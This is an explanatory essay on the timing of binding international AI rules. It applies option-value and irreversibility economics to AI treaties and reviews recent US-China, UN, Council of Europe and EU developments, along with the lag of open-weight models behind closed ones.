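# When to Bind: Option Value, Irreversibility and the Timing of International AI Rules

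## The decision and where it stands

A binding international rule on artificial intelligence is a legal obligation that states accept toward one another, usually in a treaty. It might cap the computing power a company may use to train one model, ban a particular use, or require governments to tell one another about accidents. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Governments, researchers and AI companies disagree about whether one should, and much of the disagreement is about timing. Some want limits before the technology spreads further, while others accept that limits may be needed one day but doubt that anyone yet knows enough to write them well.

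Since the 1970s, economists have studied choices that are hard to undo, at first in cases such as whether to build on wild land. Whoever makes such a choice loses the chance to choose differently after learning more, in addition to any obvious expense. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI because signing a treaty and declining to sign one may both be hard to undo.

### Binding rules and pledges

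The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty, for its purposes, as a written agreement between states under international law, and it requires parties to carry out their treaties in good faith. A government usually consents in stages. It first signs, which commits it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. It then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament, and the treaty binds it once enough other states have ratified. "Binding" describes only a rule's legal status, not how precise the rule is, whether it is enforced or whether governments follow it.

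A government can back out of a pledge with some embarrassment, and most of what states have agreed on AI consists of pledges. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent examples, including the Pax Silica declaration, a nonbinding text on supply chains for chips and AI. The United States launched it in December 2025, and it now has 24 signatories. Within the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

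The European Union's AI Act legally binds companies, but it is the Union's own legislation, so the Union can amend it without outside agreement. In 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Parties to a treaty generally need one another's agreement to make a change like that.

### Frontier AI and compute

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now, and a treaty that named specific models would be out of date within months.

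"Compute" means the chips and computing used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the compute in a training run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

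Compute interests treaty designers because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. It is also concentrated in two countries. According to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. A limit that both countries accepted would cover about nine-tenths of that capacity, but it would miss most of it if the United States refused.

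### Three courses of action

Governments can bind now, negotiating obligations based on what they currently know and bringing them into force as soon as possible. They can wait, taking on no obligations and making no special preparations until there is better evidence. Or they can keep binding possible for later by funding now what a future treaty would need: ways to check that another state is complying, shared tests of dangerous capabilities, working systems for reporting incidents, draft texts, and officials who already know their counterparts.

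From outside, waiting and preparing look much alike, because a government doing either has signed nothing. But preparing would make an effective treaty quicker or easier to conclude. An annual conference that produces no agreed definitions, measurement methods or trained inspectors counts as waiting, however many states attend.

The answer can also differ by subject. A state could accept a treaty on AI in nuclear command, prepare for limits on training, and wait on everything else.

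### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course easily, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and change has become, in Collingridge's words, "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

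Leaded petrol, one of the book's cases, shows the mechanism. Lead compounds let refiners make high-octane fuel cheaply. Car makers designed engines around that fuel and refiners built plants to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing the engines and the refineries together.

Society can respond by trying to foresee harms sooner or by trying to keep technologies changeable for longer. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and focused on keeping technologies changeable. He advised assuming that any decision may be mistaken, and so preferring decisions whose mistakes show up early, are easy to correct, and do limited damage in the meantime. For the same reason, he was wary of relying on a single large project with a long lead time.

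The UN panel describes much the same difficulty. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

Collingridge's advice does not settle whether to sign a treaty, because both camps can use it. An opponent of early limits can point out that a treaty among many states is itself a large commitment and slow to correct. A supporter can answer that nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once its developer has put them online for anyone to download. They disagree about which mistake would be easier to correct, and that depends on how the treaty is written and how fast the technology spreads.

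The dilemma is also easy to overstate, since something is usually known early on and change is usually still possible later. Countries got rid of leaded petrol for cars, the last of them in 2021, about a century after it first went on sale. Entrenchment delayed that change by decades, and the delay caused a great deal of lead poisoning. Irreversibility is a matter of degree and has to be judged case by case.

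### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China discuss AI as part of their trade negotiations. A Chinese commerce ministry briefing, reprinted by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) as *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as leading a new AI dialogue. According to the ministry, the two sides held a first exchange during the trade talks of 20–23 September 2026 and agreed to hold another by the end of November.

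President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed immediately, and the leaders endorsed the dialogue along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American statement and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. "Superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but President Donald Trump has adopted "super intelligence" as a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence" in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, although the Chinese statement used "AI".

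Neither leader accepted any limit on development. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), Trump and Xi had rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The channel was only an outline. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

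The September agreement can also be read more favourably, as a modest step taken now to keep a later treaty possible. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported no major breakthroughs but quoted Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Bessent's plans for the dialogue also fit this reading. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two states that test models in compatible ways could more easily agree on a limit that depends on test results. They may not get that far, and the plan carried no commitment to slow development, as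 *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

The dialogue has therefore met at least once, in September. The round due in November is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and discussed AI. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

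The most specific result of Shenzhen concerns weapons, and the evidence for it is Bessent's account. In a television interview on 20 November, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule is broader and would cover a drone choosing its target, which the second might not. Bessent quoted no text that would show which the leaders meant, and on 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. For now the understanding is a pledge at most. It has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden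 affirmed, also without a treaty, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

China wants the UN, rather than the bilateral talks, to be the main channel for global rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson said so in September when asked whether the talks would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

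The UN's forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and brought together all 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society. It meets next in New York in May 2027. Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that its mandate provides for only that one further session, while the scientific panel that informs it has a three-year remit. The Dialogue has no power to impose obligations. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries to acquire and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated purpose is cooperation on innovation. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

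One international text on AI was written from the start to be binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024, after about two years of negotiation. It opened the convention for signature that September, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The Council's Treaty Office keeps a current count of ratifications.

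Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier development. It requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's duties directly or take other suitable measures. The convention excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. These exemptions include much of what a limit on frontier AI would have to cover. The convention is also easy to leave, since a party can withdraw on about three months' notice.

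### Two ways to be wrong

A government choosing when to bind can make two mistakes. The first is *rule lock-in*, which means accepting a bad rule that then stays in place. Suppose a treaty caps the compute in any one training run, and engineers later learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of that amount. The cap now obstructs harmless work and doesn't stop the dangerous models. Everyone can see this, but amending the treaty requires the consent of a state that benefits from the old cap, and that state refuses.

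A government can also find that a rule it needs comes too late (*foreclosure*). Suppose states wait for proof of serious harm. By the time it arrives, capable models are on private computers in a hundred countries, armies and hospitals depend on them, and no agreement among governments could bring the models back under control.

Binding early risks lock-in and waiting risks foreclosure, but each can also lead to the other mistake. A weak early treaty can lead to foreclosure if it satisfies the public demand for action and nobody returns to the subject. Waiting can lead to lock-in if a disaster forces governments to write, in a few weeks, a treaty that binds them for decades.

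## Value an option when one choice cannot be undone

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open in two 1974 papers, which studied cases simpler than an AI treaty because only one of the two choices was hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that a planner could either develop or leave alone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forest. In both problems, a planner who waits can still build later, but can't restore the land after building on it.

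A simple cost-benefit study replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and then picks the choice with the highest total. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions. The average doesn't account for what the planner may learn before the second decision, which the planner can use only if they have not already made the irreversible choice.

### The valley

Suppose a planner can develop or preserve a valley in each of two periods, but development is permanent. Developing it now pays 10 in this period and 30 in the next. Preserving it now pays nothing in this period, but developing it in the next would still pay 30. If the planner preserves it in both periods, there is a 0.4 probability that it turns out to contain something worth 60, such as a plant with medical uses, and otherwise it is worth 0. All payoffs are amounts of money, already discounted for delay.

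Write V(1) for the value of developing now. It is 10 + 30 = 40, whatever the valley contains.

The value of preserving the valley depends on what the planner expects to learn. Suppose first that no news will come before the second decision. The planner must then rely on the average value of a preserved valley, which is 0.4 × 60 = 24. Developing in the second period is worth 30, so the planner would develop then. The value of holding back without expected learning, written V\*(0), is therefore 30. Developing now is worth 40, so this planner develops now.

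Now suppose botanists will finish a survey of the valley between the two periods. If they find the plant, the planner keeps the valley and gets 60. If they don't, the planner develops it and gets 30. The value of holding back with learning, V̂(0), is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42. This is more than 40, so the planner should preserve the valley.

| Choice now | Plant is there (0.4) | No plant (0.6) | Average |
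|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Preserve, with no news before the second choice | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Preserve, with a survey before the second choice | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| Preserve for good | 60 | 0 | 24 |

### Quasi-option value

*Quasi-option value* is the gain from expected future information, given that the planner does not take the irreversible step now. It equals V̂(0) − V\*(0). In the valley it is 42 − 30 = 12, and counting it reverses the decision.

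Michael Hanemann supplied this notation, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used it to state the general model. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second. Let 0 stand for a preserved valley, 1 for a developed one, and θ for whatever the planner doesn't yet know. E means the average over the possible values of θ. Then:

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

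V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The last two lines differ only in the order of two operations: without learning, the planner averages over θ and then picks the better choice, while with learning, the planner picks the better choice for each θ before averaging. Picking separately for each θ can never do worse than making one choice for all of them, so quasi-option value is never negative.

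This argument does not require the planner to dislike risk. The valley's planner cares only about average payoffs, and the 12 still appears.

An older kind of "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, is what people would pay beyond a good's expected value to keep it available for possible future use. This value comes from risk aversion, as *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains, whereas Arrow and Fisher's comes from learning.

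The 12 can be read as a tax on developing now. A planner who ignored the survey would compare 40 with 30 and develop. With the tax, the same planner would compare 28 with 30 and preserve, which is the right decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development that corrects for the missing information. A planner who has already worked out the 42 does not need the correction, and adding 12 to 42 would count the survey's value twice.

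Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note replied to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. They traced the disagreement to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of preserving. The valley example shows the difference. If developing yielded 15 in the first period rather than 10, V(1) would be 45 and preserving would be worth 3 less than developing, even though the survey would still add 12 to the value of a preserved valley. In a passage that the note quotes, Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

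The planner should pay at most 2 for the survey, even though the option value is 12. Without a survey the planner develops and gets 40, and with one the planner preserves and gets 42. If a law already protected the valley during the first period, the survey would be worth the full 12, because the planner would get only 30 without it. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call the option value a *conditional* value of information, meaning conditional on holding back. It is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information, so using it to set a research budget could lead to serious overspending.

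### Real option value

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated a firm's chance to build a factory like a financial option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something later. A firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for news, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the cost of investing.

Their measure, *real option value*, is the most a planner can get when free to wait and learn, minus the most the planner can get when forced to make a permanent choice today. In the valley, a planner who can wait gets 42. A planner who must choose today can get 40 from developing or 24 from preserving forever, and so develops. Real option value is therefore 42 − 40 = 2.

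For some years economists were unsure whether quasi-option value and real option value were the same. Fisher (1997) took up the question in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and the version published in 2000 tried to show that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not. Traeger (2014) then gave the exact relation in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, assuming the planner preserves. Real option value is the *net* value of preserving when the planner will learn, so it also accounts for what the planner gives up by not developing today.

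The working-paper version, Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, breaks the difference into parts, and the parts are easy to find in the valley. Preserving forever is worth 24. Being allowed to develop later, even with no news, raises that to 30, and Traeger calls this gain of 6 the "simple option value". The survey raises it again to 42, which is the quasi-option value of 12. Together they add 18 to the value of preserving. Against this, developing now beats preserving forever by 40 − 24 = 16, which is the project's net present value in an ordinary now-or-never study. So:

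real option value = 12 + 6 − 16 = 2

This form of the sum holds whenever waiting is the best choice and developing now is worth at least as much as preserving forever. When waiting is not the best choice, real option value is zero, because a planner can ignore an option. If the first-period payoff were 15, the sum would be −3, but real option value would be 0 and quasi-option value would still be 12.

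Traeger's rule is to compare net present value with both gains from waiting together. The gains total 18 and the net present value is 16, so waiting is better by 2. Comparing the 16 with the quasi-option value of 12 alone would wrongly favour development, because the net present value is calculated as if a valley preserved now could never be developed later. Fisher and Hanemann reach the same answer more directly. When development has the higher average payoff in the second period, as here, they compare quasi-option value with the first-period loss from waiting. That loss is 10, so waiting is again better by 2.

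In other problems the two measures are equal. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 2 or 0, with equal chances. Investing now breaks even on average, so the firm gives up nothing by waiting, and both measures equal half the discount factor (the present value of 1 unit received one period later). If the good outcome returns 4 instead, investing now earns 1 on average. Waiting for the news and investing only if it is good earns 1.5 on average, but one period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, so real option value is 0.35, while quasi-option value is 0.45. If the discount factor is below two-thirds, the firm should invest at once.

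Studies define "quasi-option value" in different ways. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving for good, whichever is higher. For the valley, this gives 2. Other studies may subtract something different, so it is worth checking how a published figure was calculated.

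Real option value is the simpler test of whether to wait, because the planner should wait whenever it is positive. Quasi-option value is more useful for understanding why, since it separates what the planner gains by learning from what they lose by waiting.

### The irreversibility effect

The *irreversibility effect* is the result that, under stated conditions, the prospect of learning favours the choice that can still be reversed. The proof is short for an all-or-nothing problem like the valley. After development, news comes too late to change the decision, so V(1) is 40 with or without the survey. But if the valley is still intact, news can raise the value of holding back and can't lower it. Better information can therefore turn a decision to develop into a decision to preserve, but it can't do the reverse.

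In Graham-Tomasi's example of tropical rainforest, the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more forest now, whichever way the planner expects the findings to go. If the research shows that forests are worth less than people believe, the planner can still cut the forest down.

The result requires the planner to start with the same beliefs whether or not more information is on the way. The information must arrive as time passes, whatever the planner does, which economists call *passive learning*. It must also arrive before the second decision and be able to change it.

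If no information will arrive, V̂(0) and V\*(0) are both 30, so quasi-option value is zero. It is also zero if the information, however good, would not change the decision. Suppose the plant, if it exists, is worth 25 rather than 60. The planner would then develop in the second period whatever the botanists found, so waiting for their findings would lose 10 without any benefit.

Most real information is neither perfect nor useless. Suppose the botanists are right with probability *a*, whether or not the plant is there. Following their advice is then worth 12 + 30*a*. A perfect survey gives 42, as before. A survey that is right 80 percent of the time gives 36, so quasi-option value falls to 6 and the planner should develop now. At 60 percent it falls to zero, because the planner would do just as well by ignoring the result. Waiting is better than developing now only if the botanists are right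 more than about 93 percent of the time.

The best choice also depends on the initial chance of finding the plant. With a perfect survey, preserving is best whenever that chance is above one-third. Without any survey, it is best only when the chance is above two-thirds. The prospect of a survey therefore changes the decision only when the chance is between one-third and two-thirds. Below that range the planner should develop with or without a survey, and above it the planner should preserve.

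Economists have few estimates of how large this effect is in practice. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit through a new crop, and a 90 percent chance that developing the land would pay. The expected later benefits were $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation. Even with the odds favoring development, quasi-option value came to $328 million, and developing at once made sense only if it paid at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

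The field studies that the OECD chapter reviews differ on how large option value is. Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty justified keeping more of Costa Rica's forest, but that this mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a 2008 survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect. The discount people wanted for committing now, rather than waiting a year to learn more, was over 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the clean-up. That survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured what people said they would pay, not what a well-informed planner would calculate.

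People seem to behave roughly as the theory recommends. A laboratory test in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take less irreversible positions.

### Epstein's condition

Many decisions allow intermediate choices, such as developing a third of the valley. Some of the results for two-way choices then need changing, as Hanemann noted in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Epstein gave the most general treatment in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980).

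In Epstein's model a planner first chooses an amount x₁, which here will mean the amount of irreversible commitment. A signal then arrives, such as the result of a study, and the planner updates the probabilities of the possible states of the world, z₁, z₂ and so on. Call the updated probabilities ξ. The planner then chooses x₂ from whatever range C(x₁) the earlier choice has left open. The best expected result from that point is

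J(x₁, ξ) = max Σᵢ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ), where x₂ must lie in C(x₁).

U is the planner's overall payoff. Let x₁\* be the best first choice when the planner expects a more informative signal, and x₁\*\* the best first choice with a less informative one. A signal counts as more informative if every possible user would do at least as well with it, whatever that user's aims. Epstein assumes that J is smooth and concave in x₁ and that each problem has a single best answer, and proves that:

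- if ∂J/∂x₁, taken at x₁\*, is concave in ξ, then x₁\* ≤ x₁\*\*, so the planner commits less now;
- if it is convex in ξ, then x₁\* ≥ x₁\*\*, so the planner commits more now.

∂J/∂x₁ is how much a little more commitment today adds to the best result the planner can later reach, given what the planner then believes. A better signal spreads those later beliefs out towards certainty one way or the other, without changing their average. If ∂J/∂x₁ is concave in those beliefs, the spread lowers its average value, so the planner commits less today. If it is convex, the planner commits more.

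In Epstein's example of farms and highways, a planner can pave farmland today or later but can't unpave it. Paving one more hectare today does no later harm if the planner would have paved it anyway, and some harm if the planner would have wanted it as a farm. The later effect is therefore zero or negative, with a kink where the planner switches between wanting a road and wanting a farm. That shape is concave, so, as expected, the prospect of more information means less paving now. Because of the kink, only some information affects today's decision. Blurring together two messages that would both have led the planner to pave more land changes nothing today, but blurring a message in favour of farms with one in favour of roads leads the planner to pave more today.

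### When more learning favours more commitment

The irreversibility effect can fail in a simple problem about saving. A person divides wealth among three periods. Savings carried into the second period earn a known return, and savings carried into the third earn an uncertain one, about which some news arrives in the second period. Spending is irreversible, since money already spent can't be saved. More informative news makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the person better off in future on average, which is a reason to spend more today. Epstein found that the balance depends only on the person's relative risk aversion. The prospect of news raises saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, as the irreversibility effect would suggest, and raises spending today if it is above 1.

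The reversal can be quite small. Suppose relative risk aversion is 2, there is no discounting, the first return just gives the money back, and the second is equally likely to quadruple it or cut it to a quarter. Someone who will learn the second return in time spends 29.7 percent of their wealth in the first period, compared with 28.9 percent for someone who will learn nothing in advance.

Dislike of risk may not cause the reversal, despite the name of that number. In Epstein's formula, the number also sets how willing the person is to shift spending between periods. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, separated the two in simulations. The reversal appeared only when people were reluctant to shift spending between periods, whatever their attitude to risk. The valley's planner adds up money across periods, so the problem doesn't arise.

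Economists disagree about how common such exceptions are. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose use may cause damage later. They found that expected scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads someone to hold resources back. Narain and colleagues object that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can occur even when they are not met. Part of the dispute is about whether the condition must cover every possible signal. By Epstein's theorem, when ∂J/∂x₁ is neither concave nor convex, some signals raise the first choice and others lower it. A planner who wants a rule that holds for every signal therefore needs a strict condition, but a planner considering one particular study may not.

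Narain and colleagues also show that it can be hard to tell which choice is more flexible. In another of Epstein's models, a firm orders machines first and hires workers later, after news about prices. The prospect of news may lead it to order more machines or fewer. Epstein considered this result ambiguous. Narain and colleagues reply that if workers can't easily replace machines, a large stock of machines gives the firm a wider range of output to choose from, so buying more is the flexible choice. This rescues the irreversibility effect partly by redefining flexibility, though the definition is sensible because the firm cares about how much it can still produce. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper on the same problem, offers a more direct test. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible.

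Learning can also favour commitment when a planner can find out only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody will know whether a structure holds commercial quantities until someone drills. The irreversible step may limit how the planner can use the information, but it also produces that information, which strengthens the case for taking part of the step. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear altogether when only an irreversible commitment yields the information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

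Fisher and Hanemann thought that going ahead is the only way to learn less often than it seems. Uncertainty about a wild valley is mostly about the value of what is already there, which biologists can study without developing it. Where learning does require development, they asked how much is needed. A few exploratory wells may show whether there is oil, so the need to learn doesn't justify building the whole field.

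## List what each choice makes hard to undo

In the economists' valley, only development was permanent, so the planner only had to list what building would destroy. A government considering an AI treaty needs one list of the ways a bad rule could stay in force (rule lock-in) and another of the options that could be lost while no rule exists (foreclosure).

For each entry, the government should ask what reversal would cost, how long it would take and who could block it. The last question is easy to skip, but someone with a veto can stop even a cheap, quick change. Specific entries are easier to assess. A lawyer can estimate how long forty states would need to raise a particular cap on training compute, but nobody can say how long "regulation" takes to reverse.

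### Rule lock-in

Under the amendment clause of the Council of Europe's AI convention, an approved amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it. An amendment therefore fails if one party refuses it or one parliament never votes on it. A party can withdraw on about three months' notice, so a state bound by a bad rule could get out sooner than it could get the rule changed, but it would lose whatever the other parties had promised in return.

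Some treaties can be amended without unanimity and still change slowly. The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty against dumping waste at sea, forbids countries to export waste for dumping. This also stopped them from sending captured carbon dioxide abroad for storage under the seabed, so in 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to allow it. The amendment needs acceptance from 37 of the 55 parties and had 15 in 2025, according to IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*. Japan ratified it that December, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*. Germany's parliament approved it in March 2026, but the total was still far below the threshold, according to Zero Emissions Platform's *From barrier to enabler*.

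In 2019 the parties adopted a Norwegian proposal that lets any of them apply the amendment provisionally, so the old ban blocked willing states for ten years rather than seventeen. Provisional application worked because one country's carbon exports make little difference to the others. It would work badly for a cap on frontier AI, where each state accepts the limit because its rivals do.

Making a treaty stricter can take just as long. In 2005 states adopted an amendment to the convention on protecting nuclear material to cover more of the risk from terrorism and smuggling. The head of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, called it "the single most important step" the world could take for nuclear security. Even so, getting the required approval from two-thirds of the parties took nearly 11 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016).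 Governments that accept a weak AI treaty now, meaning to strengthen it later, should expect similar delays unless they include an easier amendment process.

A rule also becomes harder to change as people organise their work around it. Companies hire compliance staff, agencies train inspectors, and testing firms earn fees from certifying products. A company that has already paid to comply may come to like a rule that keeps out rivals who haven't.

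Technical standards strengthen this dependence because they turn a legal duty into something an engineer can build and test. If a treaty required AI chips to count the operations they perform, manufacturers would design the counter into the hardware. If inspectors later found that another measure tracked danger better, they might have to wait for a new generation of chips before they could use it.

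Laws can come to depend on one another too. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. If the EU repealed the Act once the convention was in force, it would need another way to keep its promise to the other parties.

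### The Digital Omnibus

Rules can be postponed after they are adopted, although people who oppose early limits often say that rules, once made, stick. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the Act's duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

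The change took just over eight months. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments also had to approve it, but only by a qualified majority, so no single government could veto it.

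This is good evidence that lawmakers can correct a major AI rule quickly, but weaker evidence that they can do so once the rule is in operation. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer any duty that already applied, including the Act's bans and its obligations for general-purpose models. It did loosen one such duty, so that companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to support that understanding. But most of the relief concerned duties that hadn't started, and companies had had little to build around because the standards were missing.

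The Omnibus is even weaker evidence about treaties, because a majority in Brussels could outvote the opponents, whereas a treaty party usually has to win over other states, including any that gain from the existing text. Reopening a text also invites new demands. The Omnibus, for example, postponed the high-risk duties but also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Each treaty party could likewise ask for something before agreeing to a correction. Yet the problem that prompted the Omnibus could easily arise under a treaty too, since negotiators can set a start date before anyone has written the standards or trained the inspectors.

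The same case may worry supporters of limits for a different reason. If legislators can postpone a duty in its last week, companies have less reason to prepare for the next one. A rule that is easy to change reduces lock-in, but it is also a weaker commitment.

### Foreclosure

The clearest entry on the other list is the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that these options are "lost permanently" once weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. The same loss of control means that a provider can't change or retire an open model that someone relies on, which the analysis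 counts as a benefit.

The time an open model takes to catch up with closed ones limits how long governments have to act. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

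The exact lag depends partly on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Three earlier flagship releases, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 71, 130 and 95 days behind at launch, with no clear trend. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

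Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag seems longer for hacking, which particularly worries governments. It was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for two models it tested in mid-2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that these results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April.

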